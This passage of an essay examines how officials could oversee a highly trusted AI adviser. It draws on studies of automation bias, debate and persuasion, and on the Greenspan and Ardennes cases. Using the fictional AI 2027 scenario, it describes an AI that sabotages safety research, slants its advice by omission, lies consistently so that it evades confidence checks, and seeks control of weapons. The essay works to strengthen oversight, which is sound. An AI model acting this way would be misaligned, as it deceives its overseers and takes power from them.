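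Pedersen and colleagues point out that the two studies measured different things, because the Norwegian doctors had stopped using the AI by the last measurement, while the Polish doctors were still using it for other patients. People may lose some skill while they work with an AI and recover it after they stop. That recovery would be little help to officials who consult an AI every day, because their judgment would be weakest while they needed it to assess the AI's advice. Doctors also practise spotting polyps many times a week. An official who let an AI weigh his policy options would have far fewer chances to practise and would wait much longer to find out how well he had done.

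### Whether a weaker judge can catch bad advice

Even an attentive official whose skills hadn't declined would know less than Agent-5. Researchers who study how people could supervise advanced AI imitate this gap with a set-up called consultancy. A judge chooses between two answers to a question about a text that she can't read. A consultant who can read it argues for one of the answers, which is wrong half of the time. The judge can question the consultant before she decides. In another set-up, called debate, two experts who have read the text argue for different answers, so each has a reason to expose the other's false claims.

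*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael et al., 2023) compared debate with consultancy, in which the judge hears from a single adviser, using mostly human experts. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy. With more skilled experts, debate worked better and consultancy worked worse. If that pattern continues, a single adviser becomes more dangerous to rely on as it gets better at arguing, unless the judge has some other reason to think it honest.

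Two studies from 2024 used AI experts. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Akbir Khan and colleagues found that human judges chose correctly 88% of the time after reading debates, compared with 60% without help. In *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, Zachary Kenton and colleagues used weaker AIs as judges and tested a wider range of questions. Debate led to more accurate judgments than consultancy on every type of question when the consultant argued for a randomly assigned answer. Debate also improved on the judge answering alone when the questions were about a text that only the debaters could read, but the results were mixed when everyone had the same information, as in mathematics.

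A later experiment at Google DeepMind gave less encouraging results for debate. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked people recruited online to judge whether sentences written by an AI were accurate. A second AI, built to check facts, judged 87.7% of the 1,918 sentences correctly, while a typical person working alone judged 75.1% correctly. Some people then got help from this second AI on the sentences where its confidence was lowest. One group saw it argue for both verdicts in a single-turn debate with no replies. They did no better than people without help, whether the AI's own verdict was right or wrong, and may have ignored the debate.

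When people saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, they did better on the sentences where it was right and worse on those where it was wrong, and the two effects cancelled out. When they saw only its search results and quotations, they did better where it was right (79.3% correct, compared with 71.3% without help) and no worse where it was wrong. But this benefit disappeared as people got more practice. By then, seeing the full output with the AI's verdict and stated confidence made them less accurate than they were without help.

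The people were less accurate than the AI overall, but they still improved its results. The AI was right about only 60.5% of the 280 sentences it was least sure of, while a majority vote of people without help was right about 71.3% of them. Overall accuracy rose from 87.7% to 89.3% when people decided those sentences and the AI decided the rest, and to 91.3% when the people also saw the AI's evidence. A checker can therefore improve on a more accurate adviser, as long as the two tend to make different mistakes and someone knows when to ask the checker.

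That last condition depends on the adviser's honesty. Jain and colleagues ran the AI 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence by how often the runs agreed. An AI that lied about a subject would presumably tell the same lie every time, so it would score as highly confident and the procedure would never pass its answer to a human. The AI could also leave out the evidence that would have exposed the lie.

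An adviser's good record makes a weak checker's objections less likely to be right. In the consultancy experiments, the judge expects the consultant to be wrong half of the time, so she has good reason to be suspicious. Suppose instead that an official rightly believes that 99% of an adviser's recommendations are sound, and that he employs a reviewer who objects to 60% of the bad ones and 10% of the good ones. Out of 1,000 recommendations, the reviewer will object to six bad ones and 99 good ones. If rejecting a good recommendation did as much harm as accepting a bad one, the official would be right to overrule any one objection. But if he overrules them all, the reviewer has no effect. He has to investigate each objection instead, which means 105 investigations to find six bad recommendations.

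### Why a convincing explanation is not a check

A busy official might prefer to ask the adviser for its reasons and check those. *Trusting the Tool* summarises earlier research which found that explanations can make people rely on an AI too much. They reduce over-reliance only when verifying the AI's answer is easy compared with solving the problem alone. The official can check the sums in a clear explanation of a tax calculation, but may find little to verify in an equally clear explanation of what a rival's secret weapons programme will produce by next year.

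AI systems are already very persuasive. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AIs and people try to change volunteers' minds about British policy questions in written conversations. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics, had about eight paid hours to prepare and could win up to £1,000. On a 100-point scale of agreement, the debaters moved people 8.3 points further than a neutral chat did, and the AIs moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did. Forty-three of the debaters then spent eight hours studying how the AI had beaten them, but were still less persuasive than it.

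The AIs seem to have beaten the debaters by saying more. They averaged 294 words a reply and answered almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers slowed one AI down and limited the length of its messages, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The restricted AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 37 for an unrestricted one. Across the different kinds of persuader, the total number of claims was a better predictor of how far people changed their views than the number of accurate claims.

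The listeners could hardly tell when claims were false. The share of false claims in a conversation correlated at only 0.05 with their sense that the other side had lied or made things up. They felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones. So if an official feels well informed after talking with an AI, that feeling is little evidence that it told him the truth.

Most of the effect had worn off five to ten months later. Among the people who answered again, the AIs' influence had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. In another part of the study, an AI raised more than three times as much extra money for charity as professional fundraisers did, but about four and a half months later neither had a detectable effect on new donations. One conversation is unlikely to give an AI much lasting influence over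 anyone. Hackenburg and colleagues think an AI's influence in practice may depend on how often people talk to it, and the officials in *AI 2027* consult Agent-5 daily.

### From volunteers to senior officials

Most participants in these experiments spent a short time on questions that would never affect them. Senior officials have careers to protect and expert staff to consult. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that automation bias varies with the task, the system's design and how accountable people are for the result. Officials might therefore check an AI much more carefully than volunteers do, at least in the first weeks. Some might never come to rely on it, just as they never relied on the prediction market.

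Over months, other differences between an official and a volunteer would discourage checking. The official would have more to do, would see far more successes in a row, and might fall behind his rivals if he stopped to verify everything. The colonoscopy studies are the closest to his situation because they followed professionals at work for months, but their results conflict on whether skill declines. The experiments show that each step can happen to ordinary people within an hour or so. We can only guess how far officials would go through all these steps in a year, though the flight simulator study suggests that attention can lapse quickly.

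One remedy researchers have tested is to make people decide before they see the AI's advice. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca and colleagues tried this and similar measures on 199 people. The measures reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, but people most disliked the ones that worked best. The measures also helped mainly people who enjoy thinking hard. An official under pressure would be tempted to write down the first answer that came to mind and then adopt the AI's. If he took the exercise seriously, he would at least keep using his own judgment, but an overconfident official might then cling to his first answer when the AI was right.

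Another remedy is to plant errors during training. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (2008), Bahner, Hüper and Manzey gave 24 people an automated aid for diagnosing faults in a simulated plant. Those who had seen the aid fail during training checked its diagnoses more thoroughly afterwards, though the training didn't remove the risk completely. The flight simulator system whose reliability varied had a similar effect, because its less reliable periods kept people alert.

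A department could keep this up permanently by having someone slip false recommendations among the adviser's real ones. The department could then also estimate how many errors its reviewers miss. If they caught 28 of 40 planted errors, or 70%, and found 14 real errors in the same period, the adviser had probably made about 20, of which six got through. The estimate assumes that real errors are as easy to spot as planted ones. Deliberate errors by an adviser like Agent-5 would be much harder to spot, because it would design them to get past the reviewers.

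The flight simulator results are also a reason to employ people who do nothing but check, since participants with no other task caught failures very well. But those participants worked for half an hour at a time and watched for malfunctions they could recognise. Reviewers of an AI's policy advice would have to stay alert for months, looking for a kind of failure they might never have seen.

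## How earned authority protects bad advice from critics

A reviewer who spots bad advice still has to persuade an official to reject it. The official will reasonably ask why he should believe the reviewer when the adviser has been right so often. An adviser's record can therefore protect its bad advice even when everyone involved is thinking sensibly.

### Sound reasoning from the wrong number

Suppose an official believes that his adviser is right on 95% of yes/no questions, so the odds that any one answer is correct are 19 to 1. Then a critic who is right 70% of the time contradicts it. She had a 30% chance of doing so if the adviser is right and a 70% chance if it is wrong, so her objection multiplies the odds by 3/7. They fall to about 8 to 1, and the adviser is still 89% likely to be right. Each further critic who independently reaches the same view multiplies the odds by 3/7 again:

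| Critics who contradict the adviser | Chance it is right, starting from 95% | Chance it is right, starting from 74% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 95% | 74% |
| One | 89% | 55% |
| Two | 78% | 34% |
| Three | 60% | 18% |
| Four | 39% | 9% |

If the adviser is 95% reliable, the official should side with it against three critics and change his mind only when a fourth agrees with them. But he took that figure from earlier questions, which the adviser may have had no reason to lie about. If there is a 23% chance that it is lying this time, its effective reliability falls to 74% under the formula, and two critics should be enough to change his mind.

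By the same calculation, the official is right to dismiss two critics who agree only if he is at least 88% sure that the adviser is honest on this particular question. For three critics, he has to be 97% sure. If he dismisses them without having thought about the adviser's honesty, he is assuming a figure that high without noticing.

This changes if the critics aren't independent. Suppose four critics all repeat a shared source, such as a leaked memo, half the time and think for themselves the other half. The source is right 70% of the time. If all four contradict the adviser, it is still 86% likely to be right, compared with 39% if the critics were independent. With ten such critics the figure is 89%, because ten critics who all agree are probably repeating the source.

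Independent evidence matters more than the number of people who present it. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's researchers have two reasons to suspect Agent-4. It does better at some safety research when they disrupt its thinking with random noise, as though it had been using some of its intelligence to sabotage the work. Tools that partly read its thoughts also keep detecting ideas of deception and takeover. Kokotajlo and colleagues write that each anomaly alone could pass for the usual strangeness of AI, but together they form a troubling pattern. A manager who hears about the anomalies one at a time and dismisses each on its own will never see that pattern.

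The official also has to count the reviewers who found nothing wrong with the advice. If ten people reviewed it independently and four objected, the six who agreed outweigh them, and he should be more confident than before. But the six don't count as independent evidence if they formed their opinion by asking the adviser. By 2028, nearly every senior official in the story has spent months talking to Agent-5 for hours a day, so four outside critics might face a thousand supporters, none of whom reached their view independently.

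### The critics' own records

A misaligned adviser can make its critics' record of predictions worse by behaving well. After the Committee's vote, Agent-4 proceeds more cautiously "so as not to vindicate the worriers". By mid-2028 the AI safety community has become "the butt of jokes" because it has repeatedly predicted disasters that haven't happened. Some of its members admit they were wrong. Others repeat the same suspicions, which sound more like a conspiracy theory each time, but even they often soften after long conversations with Agent-5.

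Critics whose warnings fail should lose some standing, but they often lose more than they should. A critic might put the chance of a financial crisis at 10% a year while everyone else thinks it is practically zero. Five years then pass without a crisis. If she was right, there was a 59% chance of that (0.9⁵), so an official who started with even odds between the two views should still think there is a 37% chance that hers is correct. If he remembers her only as the woman who keeps predicting a crisis, he will count five failures and stop listening. She may be partly to blame if she gave neither a probability nor a date, because he then had no better way to judge her warnings.

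Failed warnings also count against people who never made them. In *AI 2027*, some people notice that Agent-5's advice is slanted, and the public dismisses them as Luddites because earlier warnings about bioweapons and stock market crashes did not come true. If the same people gave both sets of warnings, being wrong about bioweapons is some evidence that they have poor judgment about AI. It is much weaker evidence about whether Agent-5 leaves things out of its advice, because a critic could notice omissions without being able to predict anything.

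When outcomes never become clear, an official may end up judging critics by how often they agree with the adviser. This does little harm while the adviser is honest. If the adviser is right 95% of the time and a critic is right 70% of the time, they will agree on 68% of questions, so the official will underrate the critic only slightly. But on subjects where the adviser always lies, they will agree only 32% of the time, so the critic will seem less accurate than a coin toss on the subjects where the official needs her most.

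### Omissions and excuses

Agent-5's critics complain mainly about what it leaves out. Suppose a general asks whether Agent-5 should run the army's supplies. It predicts that deliveries will be faster and cheaper, and both forecasts come true. It barely mentions that the army will then be unable to move without it. The two correct forecasts improve its record, and the omission can't be counted as a failed forecast. If someone complains, Agent-5 can reply that it thought the point was minor, and useful summaries do leave out minor points.

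One omission therefore proves almost nothing, but many might. A department could ask reviewers, working without the adviser, to list the important arguments on a range of past questions. Suppose they find 50 arguments against the adviser's interests and 50 that don't affect those interests, and the adviser had mentioned 30 of the first kind and 45 of the second. A gap that large would arise by chance less than once in a thousand. The critics in *AI 2027* have only scattered examples, and presumably no access to the conversations they would need for this comparison.

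When the adviser's recommendations fail visibly, its reputation affects who gets the blame. Suppose good advice fails 20% of the time, through bad luck or poor execution, and bad advice fails 60% of the time. If an official believes that 95% of his adviser's recommendations are good, then after a failure he should think there is only a 14% chance that the advice was bad. If he believed that only half were good, the same failure should make him 75% sure that the advice was bad.

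A user would be right to excuse most of a good adviser's failures one by one, but he should still count them when he reconsiders how good the adviser is. Suppose he first thought it equally likely that the adviser gives good advice 95% of the time or 70% of the time, and 10 of its 30 recommendations have since failed. If he counts all 30 results, he should now think there is a 27% chance that the 95% figure is the right one. If he puts all ten failures down to bad luck and counts only the 20 successes, he will put that chance at 94%.

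### Permission to break the rules

In *Conformity, Status, and Idiosyncrasy Credit* (1958), the social psychologist Edwin Hollander asked why leaders, who are supposed to uphold a group's norms, also have more freedom than others to change them. He proposed that members build up credit with the group by being competent and following its rules. They can later draw on this credit to behave in ways that would get a newcomer into trouble.

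Hollander published an experiment on this in 1960. Small groups of engineering students, talking from separate booths, had to choose the best row of a table of numbers in each of 15 rounds. One member of each group was Hollander's accomplice, who recommended the right row in 11 of the rounds. He also broke the group's procedures, from the start in some groups and only later in others, for example by speaking out of turn or questioning majority rule. The students followed his recommendations more and more as his successes added up. He had more influence in the groups where he kept to the rules at first.

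Later tests support only part of this. Competence seems to earn tolerance, but it is less clear that someone has to follow the rules first. In 1972 Wahrman and Pugh ran a similar experiment and found that a competent member who broke the rules early had more influence, although the others liked him less. In 1982 Bray, Johnson and Chilstrom tested whether it was easier to win over a majority by agreeing first and dissenting later or by dissenting throughout. Agreeing first worked better in groups of men, but the two approaches worked about equally well in groups of women. In 2013 Abrams and colleagues found that people judged rule-breaking by their own group's leader more leniently than the same behaviour by an ordinary member.

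The rules in Hollander's groups were trivial, and breaking them did no damage. US commanders in *AI 2027* have a much more serious norm, that humans should control weapons, yet they set aside their discomfort about abandoning it when Agent-5 promises to counter China's new weapons. The same proposal from a junior officer would probably have counted against him. Idiosyncrasy credit is dangerous because it makes a strange recommendation seem like another sign of how far ahead the adviser is, when the strangeness ought to make people look harder.

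### A warning at Alan Greenspan's conference

In August 2005, the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City devoted its annual conference at Jackson Hole, Wyoming, to the career of Alan Greenspan, who would soon retire after 18 years as chairman of the Federal Reserve. Members of Congress "hung on his every word" and sought the wisdom of "the Oracle", as the *Los Angeles Times* reporter Puzzanghera (2008) later recalled.

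One of the speakers was Raghuram Rajan, the chief economist of the International Monetary Fund. Rajan (2005), in *The Greenspan Era*, agreed that thirty years of financial innovation had made society better off, but he worried about how fund managers were paid. They gained more from good results than they lost from bad ones, which tempted them to take risks their investors couldn't see. The easiest risk to hide is a small chance of a very large loss. A manager who guarantees other people's debts, for example, collects a fee in most years and seems to beat his rivals without taking any risk, until a borrower defaults. Rajan also doubted that banks could still supply cash to the markets in a crisis. He thought the changes in finance might have created a greater, "albeit still small", probability of a catastrophic meltdown.

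He expected people to answer that the system had already survived the stock market crash of 1987, the panic of 1998 and the fall in share prices in 2000–2001. So he asked whether those shocks had been large enough, and in the right places, to test it fully. A fall in share prices might do less harm than a shock to credit.

In the official reply, *Comments on Raghuram G. Rajan's Paper*, Federal Reserve governor Donald Kohn (2005) set out what he called the "Greenspan doctrine", which held that banks and investors are generally quite effective at protecting themselves and that regulation can weaken this protection. Kohn supported the doctrine partly with its record. Output and inflation had varied much less over the previous twenty years, and between 2001 and 2003 lenders had kept lending despite large falls in share prices and a rise in defaults. Those were good results, but, as he had just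 pointed out, they came from a period without the kind of shock that worried Rajan.

According to the Kansas City Fed's record of the discussion afterwards (2005), the former Treasury Secretary Larry Summers said he had learned a lot from Greenspan, then called the premise of Rajan's paper "slightly Luddite" and largely misguided. Arminio Fraga, a former regulator who ran a hedge fund, praised Kohn's reply but also said he found Rajan's paper stimulating. The economist Hyun Song Shin gave Rajan some support. He compared markets to London's Millennium Bridge, which swayed when it opened because each pedestrian adjusted to the movement and made it worse.

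Three years later the credit markets collapsed, and in October 2008 Greenspan told a House committee that he had relied on banks' self-interest to protect their shareholders and was in a state of "shocked disbelief" that it hadn't. He said he was shocked because for forty years or more he had had "very considerable evidence" that his free-market ideology "was working exceptionally well" (Lanman and Matthews, 2008, *Greenspan Concedes He ‘Found a Flaw’ in His Free-Market Ideology*).

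Forty years without a disaster was weaker evidence than it sounds. By the rule of three, it rules out, at 95% confidence, only disaster rates above about one every 13 years. An economist who put the chance of a meltdown at 1% a year would have expected about two thirds of forty-year periods to pass without one.

It is harder to tell how much Greenspan's authority contributed to the mistake. Besides appealing to it, Kohn argued that most fund managers work for firms with reputations to protect, and that Japan, which had kept the bank-based system Rajan considered safest, had suffered the worst financial trouble of any industrial country in the previous fifteen years. These arguments were reasonable and might have convinced someone who had never heard of Greenspan. Banks and regulators in Britain, Germany and Switzerland made similar mistakes, though they had no special reason to defer to him.

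The politicians at the hearing gave their own explanations for the crisis, recorded in the preliminary transcript of the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform's *The Financial Crisis and the Role of Federal Regulators* (2008). Henry Waxman, the Democratic chairman, blamed an ideology that considered markets infallible. Tom Davis, the senior Republican, blamed the government-sponsored mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac and a "mishmash" of regulators who each saw only part of the market. Greenspan called the crisis a once-in-a-century "credit tsunami", which made it sound like bad luck, though he also admitted a flaw in his thinking. He told the committee that he too had warned in 2005 that investors were underpricing risk. Kohn's speech from that year supports this claim, describing Greenspan as often worried about complacency in the markets.

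Rajan looks better in hindsight than he could have looked in 2005. He had given no date, had called the probability small, and hadn't singled out the subprime mortgages that started the collapse. Salon's *Yet another doomsayer gets his day in the sun* (2009) joked that his story belonged in a book of economic doomsayers who turned out to be right. Many more were wrong, but few people read about them, so anyone who learns about warnings from famous cases will think they come true more often than they do. Greenspan's record made his colleagues more confident in the doctrine than it should have, and it seems to have made some of them quicker to dismiss Rajan, though nobody can say whether they would have listened to him without it.

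### The Ardennes, December 1944

Ultra was the Allies' best source of intelligence in the Second World War. It came from codebreakers at Bletchley Park in England, who read German radio messages. Ultra had no aims and couldn't lie. Apart from the occasional German error or bluff, it showed commanders what the enemy was telling his own forces. In August 1944 it gave warning of a German counter-attack at Mortain in Normandy.

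On 16 December 1944, more than 200,000 German troops attacked a thinly held part of the American line in the Ardennes, a hilly forest in Belgium and Luxembourg. The attack surprised the Allies almost completely, and about 19,000 American soldiers died in the battle. Four days before the attack, General Omar Bradley's headquarters had issued an intelligence summary that described German strength as steadily declining. Just before the attack began, Field Marshal Bernard Montgomery's headquarters had judged that Germany could not stage a major offensive.

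Hitler had forbidden his commanders to discuss the plan by radio, so officers carried the orders by hand. Ultra therefore contained no order to attack, and the Allies could draw the wrong conclusion even if every message was true. The absence of an order served as advice, although nobody at Bletchley Park had left anything out.

Ultra's record showed that its messages were genuine, but not that it would pick up everything important, which people had to assume to treat the lack of a warning as good news. Suppose an intelligence officer thought there was a 20% chance that Germany was planning a major attack. If Ultra had a 90% chance of revealing such a plan, no warning from Ultra should have lowered his estimate to about 2%. If radio silence had cut that chance to 30%, his estimate should have fallen only to about 15%.

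Brigadier Edgar Williams, Montgomery's chief of intelligence, came close to this diagnosis in a 1945 report on Ultra. He thought intelligence officers had begun to rely on it too much, and that it had tended to become their only source instead of their best one. His opinion deserves weight because he had been one of those officers, but this explanation was also kinder to them than some of the alternatives.

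Within two weeks of the attack, Peter Calvocoressi and F. L. Lucas reviewed the Ultra decrypts at Bletchley Park and found many signs that the Germans were preparing an offensive, though nothing that clearly gave its place and date. The decrypts showed troops and aircraft moving west. The Allies had also read a message from the Japanese ambassador in Berlin reporting that Hitler had told him in September of plans for a large attack in the west after the beginning of November. The failure was therefore due at least as much to how people interpreted Ultra as to gaps in the intelligence it provided.

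Hugh Cole's official US Army history, published in 1965, explains the surprise without mentioning Ultra, which was still secret. Allied officers were thinking about their own coming offensives and assumed the Germans were thinking about them too. They thought Field Marshal Gerd von Rundstedt, a cautious professional, was making the decisions, but the plan was Hitler's. The Germans encouraged the idea that they were saving their tanks to counter an Allied advance further north. Bad weather limited air reconnaissance, and Bradley had knowingly taken a risk by leaving the Ardennes weakly defended. These reasons could have been enough by themselves to cause the surprise.

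Some officers did warn of an attack. On 9 December, Colonel Oscar Koch, the intelligence chief of General George Patton's Third Army, pointed out that the Germans were gathering opposite the Ardennes. The next day Colonel Benjamin Dickson, who did the same job for the US First Army, predicted a powerful German counter-attack, but he expected it mainly north of where it came. Dickson's reputation as a pessimist made his warning easier to discount. Koch received Ultra as well, but he also relied on many other sources. His example suggests that a commander could use an excellent source without assuming that nothing was coming because the source hadn't mentioned it.

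### When to make an exception

If an adviser is good, officials are usually right to dismiss its critics. Suppose an adviser is right 95% of the time, but an official, to be safe, treats it as only 74% reliable on every question. He will then overrule it whenever two critics who are each right 70% of the time both contradict it. Out of 1,000 questions on which the adviser is honest, he will overrule it about 110 times. The critics will be right in about 25 of those cases and wrong in about 85, so his accuracy will fall from 95% to 89%.

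On questions where the adviser lies, the same policy raises his accuracy from 5% to 51%. If all questions mattered equally, the policy would be worth adopting only if the adviser lied on more than about 12% of them. An adviser that lied that often would probably have been caught already. Lowering an adviser's standing on every question is therefore a poor defence if it lies rarely but about important things.

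Acting on warnings can do damage too. Summers thought Rajan's argument would encourage misguided policies in many countries. Kohn gave the example of a 1993 law meant to restrain executive pay. It encouraged companies to pay in stock options instead, which people later blamed for some of the accounting problems of the late 1990s. If the Allies had stopped trusting Ultra after the Ardennes, they would have given up their best intelligence.

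The official does better to keep trusting the adviser in general and to lower its standing only on particular questions. Several signs would justify that:

- The adviser gains from its own advice, especially if it would get more power or less supervision.
- A critic can name a relevant difference between this question and the ones in the record, as Rajan did when he distinguished a shock to credit from a fall in share prices.
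- Several critics have reached the same conclusion from separate evidence. Their agreement counts for more if they usually side with the adviser.
- The adviser's errors and omissions tend to favour the same outcome.
- Its defenders point to its past success and don't answer the specific objection.
- Nobody could undo the decision if the advice turned out to be bad.

A good adviser will sometimes show one or two of these signs. An honest AI might report that it could run a power plant better than people can, and it would gain control of the plant if they agreed. But Agent-5's proposal to take humans out of military decisions would give it control of weapons in a kind of war nobody had seen it fight, and humans would be unable to retake control if it proved hostile. Those three signs would be reason enough for the commanders to demand evidence that didn't come from Agent-5, whatever they thought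 of its critics.

Sometimes an official can act on a warning without deciding who is right. When Koch reported the German build-up opposite the Ardennes, Patton kept to his plan for an offensive ten days later, but he also told his staff to plan for a German attack there. The extra planning took little effort, and when the attack came he was able to turn a large part of his army north within days.
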